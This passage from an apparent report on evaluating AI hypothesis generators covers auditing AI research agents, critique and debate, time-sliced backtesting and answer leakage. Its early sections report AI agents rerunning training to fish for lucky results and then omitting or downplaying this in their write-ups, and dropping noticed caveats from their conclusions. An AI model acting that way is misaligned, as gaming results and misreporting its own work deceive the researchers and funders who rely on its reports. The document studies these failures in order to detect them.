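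Huang and colleagues gave eight models 203 tasks, many with planted problems. Agents earned perfect scores in 60.8% of attempts at checking data, 34.2% of attempts at verifying an analysis and 0.6% of attempts at proposing and revising a hypothesis. The last figure is low partly because a perfect score required novelty as well as sound reasoning. A common fault was noticing a problem but leaving it out of the conclusion. Evaluators can look for this by searching the system's working notes for caveats and checking whether each one appears in the final text.

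### Auditing the process as well as the paper

An AI's working notes can matter more than its paper, since a write-up can mislead without containing a false sentence. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores, and the transcripts show that both recognised the effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

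Reporting only the best of several runs can inflate the score considerably. If ten runs differ only by random variation, the best one will score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The biomedical equivalent would be to analyse a trial with ten definitions of a Raynaud's attack and report only the one that favours fish oil. The final paper might still describe that analysis accurately.

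Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much the missing information matters. They studied two open-source AI scientists that write machine-learning papers, using an invented task that could not have appeared in the models' training data. In one experiment, each system chose which of five projects to report. Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, then chose that project in 49% of trials, though it had never chosen it before the swap. They also built an automated auditor based on a language model to identify whether the research had a flaw. The final paper alone was close to useless for this, giving 51% accuracy. Adding the logs and code raised accuracy to 74%, so the auditor was still wrong about a quarter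 of the time.

Developers often release too little for such an audit. Of the 24 systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examined, 83% came with code but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. An evaluator should also ask for the first draft. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, attempted four autonomous research projects, of which three failed. People worked with the AI on two rounds of edits to the paper from the fourth, one to tone down overoptimistic claims. That was good practice, but the published claims are more cautious than those in the system's first draft.

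Questioning the people who submit the hypothesis also helps. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask those responsible for AI-assisted research to explain it without help from AI. They designed this for AI laboratories, but a funder could easily use a shorter version. A team that cannot explain why its AI excluded 12 patients from an analysis has probably not checked the analysis.

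### Critique and debate

Checking everything by hand is slow. A Kosmos report contains three or four discovery narratives with about 25 claims each, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important. AI can still help a human judge. In a *critique*, a second model looks for faults in the first model's answer. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and the judge picks one. Debate is meant to let the model defending the true answer point to a specific flaw in the other's case for the judge to check. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it.

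A scientist who asks a chatbot to defend its own hypothesis is using something close to consultancy, which works poorly. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments with human and AI judges found consultancy less accurate than debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

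*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment with human judges, which had 507 participants. Each judge in the main debate condition chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. With judges' votes pooled and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

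The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing with so few judges. Based on the percentages, about 92 people appear to have judged the main debates. Debate may mostly have corrected misconceptions. It also did not clearly help people judge related statements that it had not covered. Their accuracy on these rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%.

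*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for mixed results like these. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Compared with consultancy, this raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, but it made no difference for the other two pairs. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. Where debate failed, judges tended to accept or summarise the objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single critique is probably enough for most audits. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule,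 and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds where no program can check the answer.

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answers. In some earlier ones, the debaters could also quote from a text that the judge could not see, so a debate could bring out the deciding passage. Carro and colleagues note that debate helps less consistently without this advantage. A debate in 1986 about whether fish oil helps Raynaud's patients would have had no deciding passage. One side could have cited the platelet studies and the other the effect of vessel radius. The judge would have had to choose between two reasonable arguments with no trial to consult, so the more persuasive debater might have won even if that side was wrong.

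Many questions about the parts do have answers today, such as whether the mackerel study measured whole blood. The results on critique are much more relevant to these questions, and an evaluator could use them as follows:

1. Give a critic model the list of parts, the cited papers, the data and the code, but leave out the generator's own summary, which might persuade it.
2. Ask for the most serious objection to each part, along with a passage to read or a calculation to run.
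3. Have the judge read the passage or run the calculation before seeing any reply, since critics sometimes invent faults.
4. Let the generator answer the objections that survive, and check any new evidence in the same way.
5. Mark each part as supported, contradicted or undecided. The last option matters because a judge who must pick a winner will sometimes have to guess.

An evaluator can test this procedure before relying on it by planting errors in sound arguments, such as a reversed effect or a dose ten times too high, and counting how many the critic finds and the judge confirms. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using debate or similar methods in production, so there is little practical experience to draw on.

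### What a passed audit is worth

If every part passes the audit, the available evidence supports the hypothesis as stated. The hypothesis may still be false, because evidence that isn't yet available may contradict it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the hypotheses reaching an audit are true, and that 90% of the true ones pass. Suppose also that 40% of the false ones pass, because a well-argued idea can easily be wrong. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 90 true ones and 360 false ones pass. Passing therefore raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 10% to 20%, while failing lowers it to under 2%.

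With figures like these, an audit is better at saving money on weak hypotheses than at identifying true ones. How much a failure matters also depends on the error. If the generator cited the wrong paper for a well-established fact, someone can correct the citation and the hypothesis is no worse. If the effect runs in the opposite direction than the generator claimed, the argument usually fails, although the conclusion might still be true for another reason.

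If 10% of false hypotheses passed instead of 40%, half of all hypotheses that passed would be true. The actual share of false hypotheses that pass will differ between systems, and it could be high for a fluent generator because it produces equally convincing arguments for true and false ideas. Measuring this share requires hypotheses whose answers are already known.

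## Testing a system on the past with a cut-off date

The published literature contains thousands of old ideas that researchers later pursued. An evaluator can pick a past date, give a hypothesis generator only the literature published by then, and compare its proposals with later publications. This takes days rather than the years needed to test a new hypothesis.

### Finding fish oil again

The oldest version of the test is *replication of known discoveries*, which checks whether a system finds one famous link. To test a system on Swanson's first hypothesis, the evaluator collects papers from before 1986, removes any that mention both Raynaud's and fish oil, enters "Raynaud's" and notes where fish oil ranks in the results. Thilakaratne and colleagues found that this is by far the most common way to evaluate an LBD system, usually using the fish oil link or Swanson's later one between migraine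 and magnesium.

The method is popular because it is easy. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2008), in *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems*, point out that Swanson described each discovery in great detail, so his papers supply the cut-off date, the right answer and even the linking terms. But there are very few cases. Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015), in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, collected seven that earlier groups had used, all from Swanson and his collaborator Smalheiser. Besides the fish oil and migraine cases, these link magnesium deficiency to neurological disease, the hormone somatomedin C to the amino acid arginine, Alzheimer's disease to oestrogen and to the drug indomethacin, and schizophrenia to an enzyme. *The effect of word sense disambiguation accuracy on literature based discovery* reports a search for more, which found fewer than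 ten published discoveries in total.

Seven cases cannot show that a system generalises. A system that finds only 65% of such discoveries would still find all seven about 5% of the time, since 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05. The evidence is weaker still because this calculation treats the cases as a random sample that the developers had never seen, when the answers are well known. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt warn that developers can tune a system until fish oil ranks near the top. Moreau adds that earlier LBD methods had already found these discoveries, so the cases may favour systems that work like Swanson's.

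A system can also succeed just by proposing a lot. When LitLinker, Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt's own program, found magnesium for migraine, it also proposed 544 other terms, and the replication didn't show whether those were any good. One of the systems that Preiss and colleagues built found all seven discoveries, but it generated about 224 million pairs from the 1960 to 1985 papers, even after filtering.

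A system can also pass this test for the wrong reason. Before Preiss and colleagues merged synonyms and removed unhelpful types of concept, their system connected Raynaud's to fish oil through the terms "patient" and "volunteer helper", but not through blood viscosity. They concluded that a user should reject the connection on that evidence, although a check that looked only for fish oil would have counted it as a success.

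### Five cases from cancer research

One remedy is to collect newer cases. In *LION LBD*, Pyysalo, Baker and colleagues (2018) did this to test their literature-based discovery system for cancer biology. They surveyed papers from 2006 to 2016 in leading journals and picked 50 discoveries in the form of an ABC chain. They kept a discovery only if, at some earlier time, A and B had appeared together in at least 100 papers, B and C had too, and A and C had hardly ever appeared together. Domain experts then cut the remaining 16 to five by removing those that seemed too obvious or not new enough. One of the five links the protein Nrf2 to pancreatic cancer through reactive forms of oxygen.

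Pyysalo and colleagues tested these five along with five of Swanson's, using only papers published at least five years before each discovery. They had to leave out fish oil because their system doesn't cover that type of thing. They tried 48 scoring rules. The system found every discovery with every rule, but some rules ranked the right answer too low for any user to reach it. In the cancer cases, its median rank ranged from 15 to about 119,000, depending on the rule.

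The ranks also show that five cases are too few to settle which rule is best. The rule that did best on Swanson's discoveries, with a median rank of 5, had a median rank of 125 on the cancer discoveries. The median of five ranks is the rank of the middle case, so a single discovery can decide which rule looks best. Pyysalo and colleagues sensibly chose a default that did fairly well on both sets and let users switch to the other rules.

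Replication also counts every answer except the expected one as a failure. Pyysalo and colleagues checked 50 of the other suggestions from open discovery, nearly all of which had ranked above the expected answer, and judged 17 to be potential new connections. Most of the errors were links that experts already knew. A better test would credit any suggestion that later proved to be a discovery.

### The time-sliced test, step by step

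The *time-sliced test* does this by scoring everything a system proposes against the later literature. Henry and McInnes (2019), in *Indirect association and ranking hypotheses for literature based discovery*, credit the idea to Hristovski and colleagues, who published it in 2001. They ran their system on papers about multiple sclerosis from 1990 to 1995 and counted how many of its suggestions appeared in papers from 1996 to 1999. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt turned this into a more general procedure. Their test of LitLinker on Alzheimer's disease, migraine and schizophrenia went as follows:

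1. *Choose a cut-off date.* They chose 1 January 2004.
2. *Build the system from earlier papers only.* The same limit has to cover anything else the system uses, such as a dictionary of medical terms or a trained model, or there will be leakage.
3. *Define a later discovery.* They counted a drug, chemical, gene or molecular sequence that appeared with the disease in a paper published between the cut-off and 30 September 2005.
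4. *Remove what people already knew.* They dropped any term that had appeared with the disease before 2004. The remaining terms formed the *gold standard*, the list of answers that count as correct.
5. *Rank the output.* LitLinker proposed terms for each disease, with the strongest candidates at the top.
6. *Score it.* They compared LitLinker's terms with the gold standard.

A computer can do all of this, so evaluators can repeat the test for as many diseases as they like. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt later used ten randomly selected diseases and a 31-month window to compare two ways of ranking terms. Replication would have been a poor way to compare them, since two systems that both find fish oil may be equally good or very different in quality.

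The score depends on how long the evaluator waits. A correct idea that nobody publishes within the window counts as an error, so the measured precision is a lower bound on the share of proposals that will eventually be published. A window of 21 months is very short for medicine, where even the first small trial of fish oil took about two years to appear.

### Which score to use

Let T be the set of links that the system proposes and G the gold standard. Writing |T| for the number of links in T, and T ∩ G for the links in both sets,

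precision = |T ∩ G| / |T|

recall = |T ∩ G| / |G|.

Both formulas ignore order, so a system gets the same score whether its correct answers are at the top of the list or the bottom. *Precision among the top k* corrects this by looking only at the first k proposals:

precision among the top k = (correct proposals in the first k) / k.

*Average precision* uses the whole ranking. The evaluator goes down the list, calculates the precision at each correct answer, adds these values and divides the sum by |G|. A correct answer that never appears adds nothing. Mean average precision is the average of this result over many starting terms.

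An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a disease has five later discoveries, and two systems each rank 1,000 candidates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the five discoveries | 1, 3, 8, 400, 900 | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| Precision among the top 10 | 30% | 0% |
| Precision among the top 20 | 15% | 25% |
| Average precision | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Mean rank of a discovery | 262 | 14 |

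A laboratory that can test only ten ideas should compare systems by precision among the top 10. It should choose System A, which would give it three discoveries, over System B, which would give it none despite having a far better mean rank. A laboratory that can test 20 should choose System B. k should therefore match the number of experiments the laboratory can run. Average precision is more useful for comparing systems for many laboratories with different budgets. For a single disease, precision among the top 10 can take only eleven values, so the evaluator should average it over a hundred or more starting terms.

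Real results can differ in the same way. In *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery*, Crichton, Baker and colleagues (2020) tested several neural networks on BioGRID, a database of published interactions between genes and proteins. They split the data at 2016 and drew 1,000 starting terms. Their best network gave later discoveries a mean rank of 1,113, hardly better than the 1,133 of an ordinary statistical formula. They also measured *R-precision*, the share of the top R proposals that were later discovered, where R is the number of later discoveries for that starting term. The network scored 4.7% and the formula 1.4%. Crichton and colleagues argue that the top of the list should count most, since each proposal is costly to investigate and a user will hardly care whether an idea ranks 200th or 900th.

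The *Supplementary Document for 'Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based discovery'* reports that the type of network that did best on the large BioGRID test gave the five cancer discoveries a median rank of about 98,000. Another version ranked them at a median of 12 but came third on BioGRID. The comparison is imperfect because Crichton and colleagues trained the networks on different data for the two tests. They also had no spare cancer cases for tuning, so they checked each network on the test cases every few rounds of training and reported its best result. On BioGRID they tuned on separate data, so I would trust that result more.

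Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt also recommend a comparison with pure chance. If the pool holds m terms, n of them in the gold standard, then k terms picked at random will include exactly i correct ones with probability

C(n, i) × C(m − n, k − i) / C(m, k),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For the system in the earlier example, which got 10 right out of 40 when 50 of the 1,000 links were real, random picking would match the result about once in 100,000 tries. Beating chance is a low bar, though.

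### A hundred and thirty-one million suggestions

Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, ran a time-sliced test on the whole of MEDLINE. Their system used SemRep, a program that reads sentences and extracts relations such as "X treats Y". They stored the relations in a matrix M, a grid with a row and a column for every concept and a positive number wherever SemRep had found a relation between two concepts. Multiplying M by itself gives a positive number for every pair of concepts that share a linking term. If "norm" means turning every positive number into 1, the system's hypotheses are the positive entries of

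norm(M²) − norm(M).

The subtraction removes pairs that already have a direct relation. This is the ABC model applied to every concept in medicine at once.

The cut-off was the end of 2005. For the gold standard, Preiss and Stevenson took every pair that SemRep extracted from abstracts published between 2006 and 2015, and removed the pairs it had found in earlier ones. That left 1,193,495 pairs. Without any filtering, the system made an average of 34,986 suggestions per concept, many of them through linking terms as general as "patient" or "study". The best of the filters they tried discarded connections between concepts that were linked to a very large number of others. It left 131,199,050 suggestions, of which 213,193 were in the gold standard. So

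precision = 213,193 / 131,199,050 ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16%

recall = 213,193 / 1,193,495 ≈ 0.179, or 17.9%.

A researcher who entered one concept would get 2,232 suggestions on average. At a precision of 0.16%, about four of them would appear in the literature of the next ten years. The filter does not identify those four, and a laboratory that tested ten suggestions at random would have less than a 2% chance of including one of them.

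This is still much better than guessing. SemRep's relations cover about 485,000 concepts, which can form about 118 billion pairs, so a random pair would be in the gold standard only about 0.001% of the time. The system did more than 100 times better, though part of the gain probably came from avoiding rarely mentioned concepts. Preiss and Stevenson give two reasons for the low measured precision. Some good suggestions may not have been published by 2015, and others may be so obvious that nobody will ever publish them. Each reason must apply to some suggestions, but a list of 2,232 is still hard to use.

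Recall rose to 44% when merging synonyms was the only filter, but the system then made more than a billion suggestions. Allowing chains with two linking terms was a less efficient way to raise recall. With the best filter, it added about 954 million suggestions, of which only 14,805 were correct, or about one in 64,000.

Most of the filters also lost the link between Raynaud's and fish oil. The medical dictionary behind SemRep lists "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon" as separate concepts, and SemRep had missed some of the relations needed for the link. After synonyms were merged, the system still connected Raynaud's to fish oil, but only through "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". Filters that reasonably removed these irrelevant linking terms therefore removed the discovery too. Chains with two linking terms recovered it through more sensible routes, including one through blood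 viscosity and blood flow. Preiss and Stevenson therefore suggest longer chains for closed discovery, where a user already suspects a link, but not for open discovery.

The best filter in the time-sliced test recovered only three of the seven known discoveries through a single linking term. It missed both Alzheimer's cases, perhaps because Alzheimer's disease has so many connections. An evaluator who relied on replicating known discoveries would have rejected this filter, even though it did best on more than a million later pairs. The larger test is the better guide to average performance, but the missed cases show that a filter can exclude a whole disease.

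### What counts as a later discovery

All of these figures depend on the gold standard, and there are three common ways to build one. The simplest is to count *shared mentions*, which are pairs of terms that first appear together after the cut-off. This catches nearly every real discovery, but also many pairs that are not discoveries. Henry and McInnes built such a test with 200 starting terms and a cut-off of 1 January 2000, and it counted the pairing of a scar on the tonsil with "age differences" as a true discovery. A shared-mention standard would also have counted fish oil and Raynaud's as soon as Swanson's own article appeared, before any trial had reported.

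Another way is to count *extracted relations*, as Preiss and Stevenson did. SemRep extracts a pair of terms only when a sentence states a relation between them, which removes many accidental pairs. According to Henry and McInnes, between 73% and 96% of the relations it extracts are correct, depending on the type, but it finds only 55% to 70% of the relations in the text.

Preiss and colleagues measured how much the strictness of the gold standard affects the score. They ran three relation-extracting programs on abstracts from 2006 to 2010 and built three gold standards from the pairs found by at least one program, by at least two, and by all three. The table shows how a single list of 74,442,449 proposals scored against each standard. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

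| Programs that had to find the pair | Pairs in the gold standard | Correct proposals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1,964,016 | 885,203 | 1.19% | 45% |
| At least two | 98,747 | 60,120 | 0.081% | 61% |
| All three | 4,106 | 3,049 | 0.0041% | 74% |

The proposals are the same in every row, yet precision falls by a factor of about 290 while recall rises from 45% to 74%. Precision falls because a stricter standard contains far fewer pairs to match. Recall probably rises because pairs that all three programs found tend to involve well-studied concepts, which an ABC system can connect more easily. The precision of two systems is comparable only if both were tested against the same gold standard.

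The remaining option is *curated discoveries*, which people have chosen or checked by hand. Examples include the five cancer cases and the gene and protein interactions in BioGRID. Each item is much more likely to be a real finding, but curation is slow, so the set is either very small or large but limited to a narrow kind of discovery. Pyysalo and colleagues tried a time-sliced test of LION LBD on shared mentions and dropped it because they could not tell an accidental pair from a biologically significant one. Their decision is understandable, although it left them with ten cases. For a funder interested in drugs, a few hundred curated links between drugs and diseases would probably be more informative than ten cases or a million extracted pairs.

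### Telling discoveries from noise

In some tests, a system ranks true and false pairs that the evaluator has already chosen. Sybrandt and colleagues built a well-known test of this kind in 2018, and Henry and McInnes describe and reuse it. The cut-off was 1 January 2010. One set of true pairs had 4,319 that SemRep found only in later papers, and a smaller set had 1,448 from papers with at least 100 citations. Sybrandt and colleagues mixed each set with an equal number of noise pairs, which SemRep had not found either before or after the cut-off.

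The score was the *area under the ROC curve*, the chance that a randomly chosen true pair ranks above a randomly chosen noise pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best method from Sybrandt and colleagues, which combined several measures of similarity, scored 0.834 on the published pairs and 0.874 on the highly cited ones. Henry and McInnes then simply counted the linking terms that two concepts share, an idea from the 1990s, and got 0.883 and 0.909.

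These high scores partly reflect how common the terms are. On average, the first term in a highly cited pair occurred about 987,000 times in the earlier literature, compared with about 83,000 times for the first term in a noise pair. A program could therefore score well by ranking common terms highly, without identifying which of them belong together. Henry and McInnes also found that more than half of the true pairs had appeared together in MEDLINE before the cut-off, although SemRep had extracted no relation between them.

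The equal mix of true and noise pairs makes the task look easier than it is. A system with an area of about 0.87 might accept 80% of the true pairs and 20% of the noise. With equal numbers of each, its precision would be 80%. In Henry and McInnes's shared-mention test, where the system had to consider every possible partner for each starting term, only 0.089% of pairs were true. At that base rate, the same system would have a precision of

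(0.80 × 0.00089) / (0.80 × 0.00089 + 0.20 × 0.99911) ≈ 0.36%.

The choice of test also changed which method scored best. A method that compares all the terms linked to A with all those linked to C had the highest area under the curve on the pairs from Sybrandt and colleagues (0.925 for the highly cited pairs), but it did only slightly better than random on the shared-mention test. Counting linking terms was the best method on that test by a wide margin. Henry and McInnes could not tell whether such differences came from the methods or from biases in the tests, which is a good reason to run at least two tests before choosing a system.

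### Language models and the cut-off

A language model has been trained on much of the literature, so the cut-off date has to fall after its training data ends. *BioDisco* (2025) planned a time-sliced test of this kind for its team of agents, which proposes biomedical hypotheses, using a model whose knowledge ended in June 2024. Such a late cut-off leaves only a year or two of later discoveries to test against, because developers replace their models so often.

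*BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 177 hypotheses about diabetes that first appeared in 2024. The agents could search about 8.9 million earlier papers and 10.6 million relations extracted from them. Each question named two things, such as heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), and asked for the relation between them, such as "cause" or "treat". An agent proposed an answer, criticised it and revised it. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and already old model, partly to reduce the risk that it had seen the answers.

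The best agent named the right relation for 38.4% of the pairs. The same model got 36.7% without any search, and 43.4% when Yang and colleagues gave it relevant old articles, so the elaborate agent did no better than a much simpler method. Without self-criticism, the agent's score fell to 33.9%, and Yang and colleagues conclude that self-criticism notably improves performance. But the drop amounts to eight of the 177 pairs, a difference chance could easily produce. The best agent was also the best of eight versions, and another version that used self-criticism scored 33.9% as well.

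Even 38.4% may be close to guessing. BioVerge has twelve types of relation, but its rules allow only three between a disease and a chemical, and only three between a disease and a gene or genetic variant. If every pair includes a form of diabetes, as the description of the test suggests, picking one of the allowed relations at random would be right about a third of the time. The test also gives the agent a pair that researchers later published on, so it skips the hardest part of open discovery, finding that pair among millions. The results therefore show little about whether a stronger model could find new hypotheses.

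A newer model did much better on a different task. In a check reported in *BioStudyBench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol received only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after the model's cut-off. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but it matched the direction and statistical significance of 83% of the findings where the researchers had detected an effect.

This is an impressive figure from a large test, and it suggests that a model's forecast could be a useful early score for a study that someone has already designed. But researchers often ask a question because they expect a particular answer. A reader of "Does fish oil reduce attacks in Raynaud's patients?" can guess that the researchers hoped it would, and the 83% excludes studies that did not find the hoped-for effect. A funder would want to know how often the model predicts an effect when there is none. In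 the earlier formula for precision, that rate is f, and the 83% is close to r.

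## How tests on the past mislead, and the repairs

A time-sliced score can be too high because the system has already seen the answers, or because the gold standard is full of links that anyone could have predicted. It can also be too low, because a true hypothesis counts as an error until somebody tests it. One test can easily have all of these faults, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

### Answers in the model's memory

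Suppose an evaluator gives a current language model only papers from before 1986 and asks what might help Raynaud's patients. If the model proposes fish oil, that isn't evidence of insight, because its training data almost certainly included Swanson's article and many later accounts of it. Telling the model to ignore everything published after 1985 does not reliably remove what it learned, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

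Even a vague memory can distort the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat leakage as a pull on an honest forecast h toward the outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

p = (1 − w)h + wy,

where w is the strength of the pull. The Brier score falls from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)². If a model would honestly give 40% to a claim that turned out to be true, it would score 0.36. A memory that moves it halfway to the truth raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the score to 0.09, so half a memory removes three quarters of the error.

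The usual check compares a model's results on material from before and after its training data ends. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical cases, 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their cut-off than on the full set, though the largest drop was only 3.99%. Leakage may explain some of this, but medicine also changes, and a model's training data cannot include later changes.

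Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's scores on earlier and later questions can mislead. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after training had ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did better on the earlier questions, which an auditor would normally take as a sign of leakage. The likely reason is that a model's knowledge is greatest for the period just before its training ends, and this knowledge becomes outdated.

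A steady score doesn't prove that a test is free of contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that the usual drop in scores disappeared when a language model rephrased the questions, even though the solutions stayed the same. *ResearchBench* (2025), a set of tasks drawn from papers published in 2024, gave very similar scores on the papers from after July. Its developers concluded that they had avoided contamination, but similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

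#### Repairs for memory

The cleanest repair is to use only test papers that appeared after the model did. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend counting from the model's release rather than its training cut-off, because developers publish cut-offs as a guide for users, not a guarantee. This leaves very few test papers for recent models.

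Zhang and Stadie propose estimating leakage without discarding the older questions, by comparing the model with an earlier one that cannot have seen any of the answers. Suppose the newer model's average Brier score is 0.15 on questions settled before its training ended and 0.22 on later ones, while the earlier model's score goes from 0.20 to 0.23. The later questions are harder by about 0.03 even without leakage, so the other 0.04 of the newer model's rise is probably leakage. This works only if the earlier model benefits from recent knowledge in the same way as the newer one. If it is too weak to do so, the leakage will look larger than it is.

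Another option is to train a model on old text alone. One example is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such models, which uses questions about 2,344 historical events and counts correct answers about events after the training cutoff as leakage. The check is informative only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, since a weak model will fail on both earlier and later ones. A model trained on text up to 1985 could be given Swanson's test fairly, but it would have far less to learn from than a current model. Its score would also be weak evidence about the system a funder wants to use.

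Evaluators can also test whether a model has memorised the answers. *IdeaScientist* (2026) limited a system's search to papers from before 2026, then asked each of five models about ten later papers and found no reliable recall. Ten papers are too few for much confidence, because a model that remembered a quarter of all the papers would have about a 6% chance of recalling none of the ten. *IdeaScientist* rightly describes any remaining memorisation as a limitation. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's written reasoning into claims and dates each one, but this catches only knowledge that the model writes down.

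A harsher test for memory replaces the names in the question with neutral labels. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model could identify which of two candidates was the real reinterpretation of a theory, as Einstein's relativity was of Lorentz's aether theory. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names and 48% with neutral labels, where guessing would give 50%. This drop is weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on the two of the five episodes that were invented, whose outcomes the model could not have remembered. Meaningful names probably help with reasoning as well as recall. Calling EPA "compound 7" would hide Swanson's answer, but it would also hide everything the model legitimately knows about EPA.

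Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, avoid the problem by constructing the answers. They take a mechanism from a published paper, use it to generate results for the conditions in an unrelated real dataset, and replace labels that could give the answer away. They then check whether a system's hypothesis predicts the direction of change in comparisons it has not seen. Remembering the paper should help little, but the test measures how well a system reasons about artificial results, which doesn't establish whether its next hypothesis about a real disease such as Raynaud's is true.

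### Answers in search results and databases

A model with no memory of the answer may still find it by searching the web. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 already settled forecasting questions and searched for pages dated before each question opened. Google returned at least one page with major information from after the opening date for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave away the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. Some pages had an old publication date but recent updates, and others had a sidebar of current headlines.

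They then gave a model the pages for 93 questions where at least one page revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks. These were general questions, on topics such as missile launches. A date limit should be considerably safer on PubMed than on the web, since abstracts rarely change after publication.

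Limiting search results by date also doesn't change how the search engine ranks them, and a modern engine may have learned from later events which old pages matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. Evaluators can avoid this problem by searching a frozen collection with a simple word-matching program, but the system will then find less of the relevant literature.

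Biomedical databases have a similar problem. Siu, Mudaliar and colleagues (2026), in *THBKG*, point out that if an evaluator scores a 2016 decision using a 2026 database, the model gets ten years of evidence that nobody had at the time. Some of that evidence exists only because of the decision. Their remedy is a *knowledge graph*, a network of links between things such as genes, drugs and diseases, with a year attached to each piece of evidence. An evaluator can restrict the graph to what was known by any given date. Each clinical trial is entered once when it starts and again when it ends, so its result cannot appear early. The graph omits some knowledge because it leaves out annotations that have no datable source.

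In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this graph to measure the leak. They asked six open models which *drug targets* (molecules, usually proteins, that drugs act on) would enter their first trial for a given disease in the following year. For each target that did, the test included about ten alternatives that had been in trials for related diseases. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for Qwen 3-32B, the best of the models without a graph, on trials that began after its training ended.

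| Information available | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the target and disease | 0.768 |
| The same, plus the graph as it stood before the decision | 0.773 |
| The same, plus the newest graph | 0.942 |
| A count of the target's past trials in the same area, with no model | 0.754 |

With the newest graph, the model's score rose from mediocre to 0.942 because the evidence retrieved for most of the real cases, and almost none of the others, included the very trial the model was supposed to predict. That score therefore measures how well the model reads rather than how well it forecasts. This is easy to repair because trial records carry dates, which can be used to exclude later evidence. Siu and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, which answered yes or no without reasoning first, so a stronger model might make better use of the evidence that remains.

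The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions that researchers had generated from later news articles. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so the answers to such questions tend to be yes. Published papers similarly favor effects that researchers found, so a test built from them also needs questions about effects that researchers looked for and failed to find.

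### Later mentions that are not discoveries

Moreau argues that the time-sliced test has a more basic fault, because most pairs of terms that first appear together after the cut-off are not discoveries. For example, mentioning both Alzheimer's disease and the elderly in a new paper is not a discovery. In Moreau's view, the test therefore measures how well a system predicts shared mentions, and its score can't show whether the system predicts insights.

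A noisy gold standard can even rank the worse of two systems higher. Suppose it contains 300 real discoveries and 700 meaningless pairs, and counts them all as correct answers. System A finds 10% of the discoveries and 40% of the meaningless pairs, so it scores 310. System B finds 40% of the discoveries and 10% of the meaningless pairs, so it scores only 190, although it found four times as many real discoveries as A.

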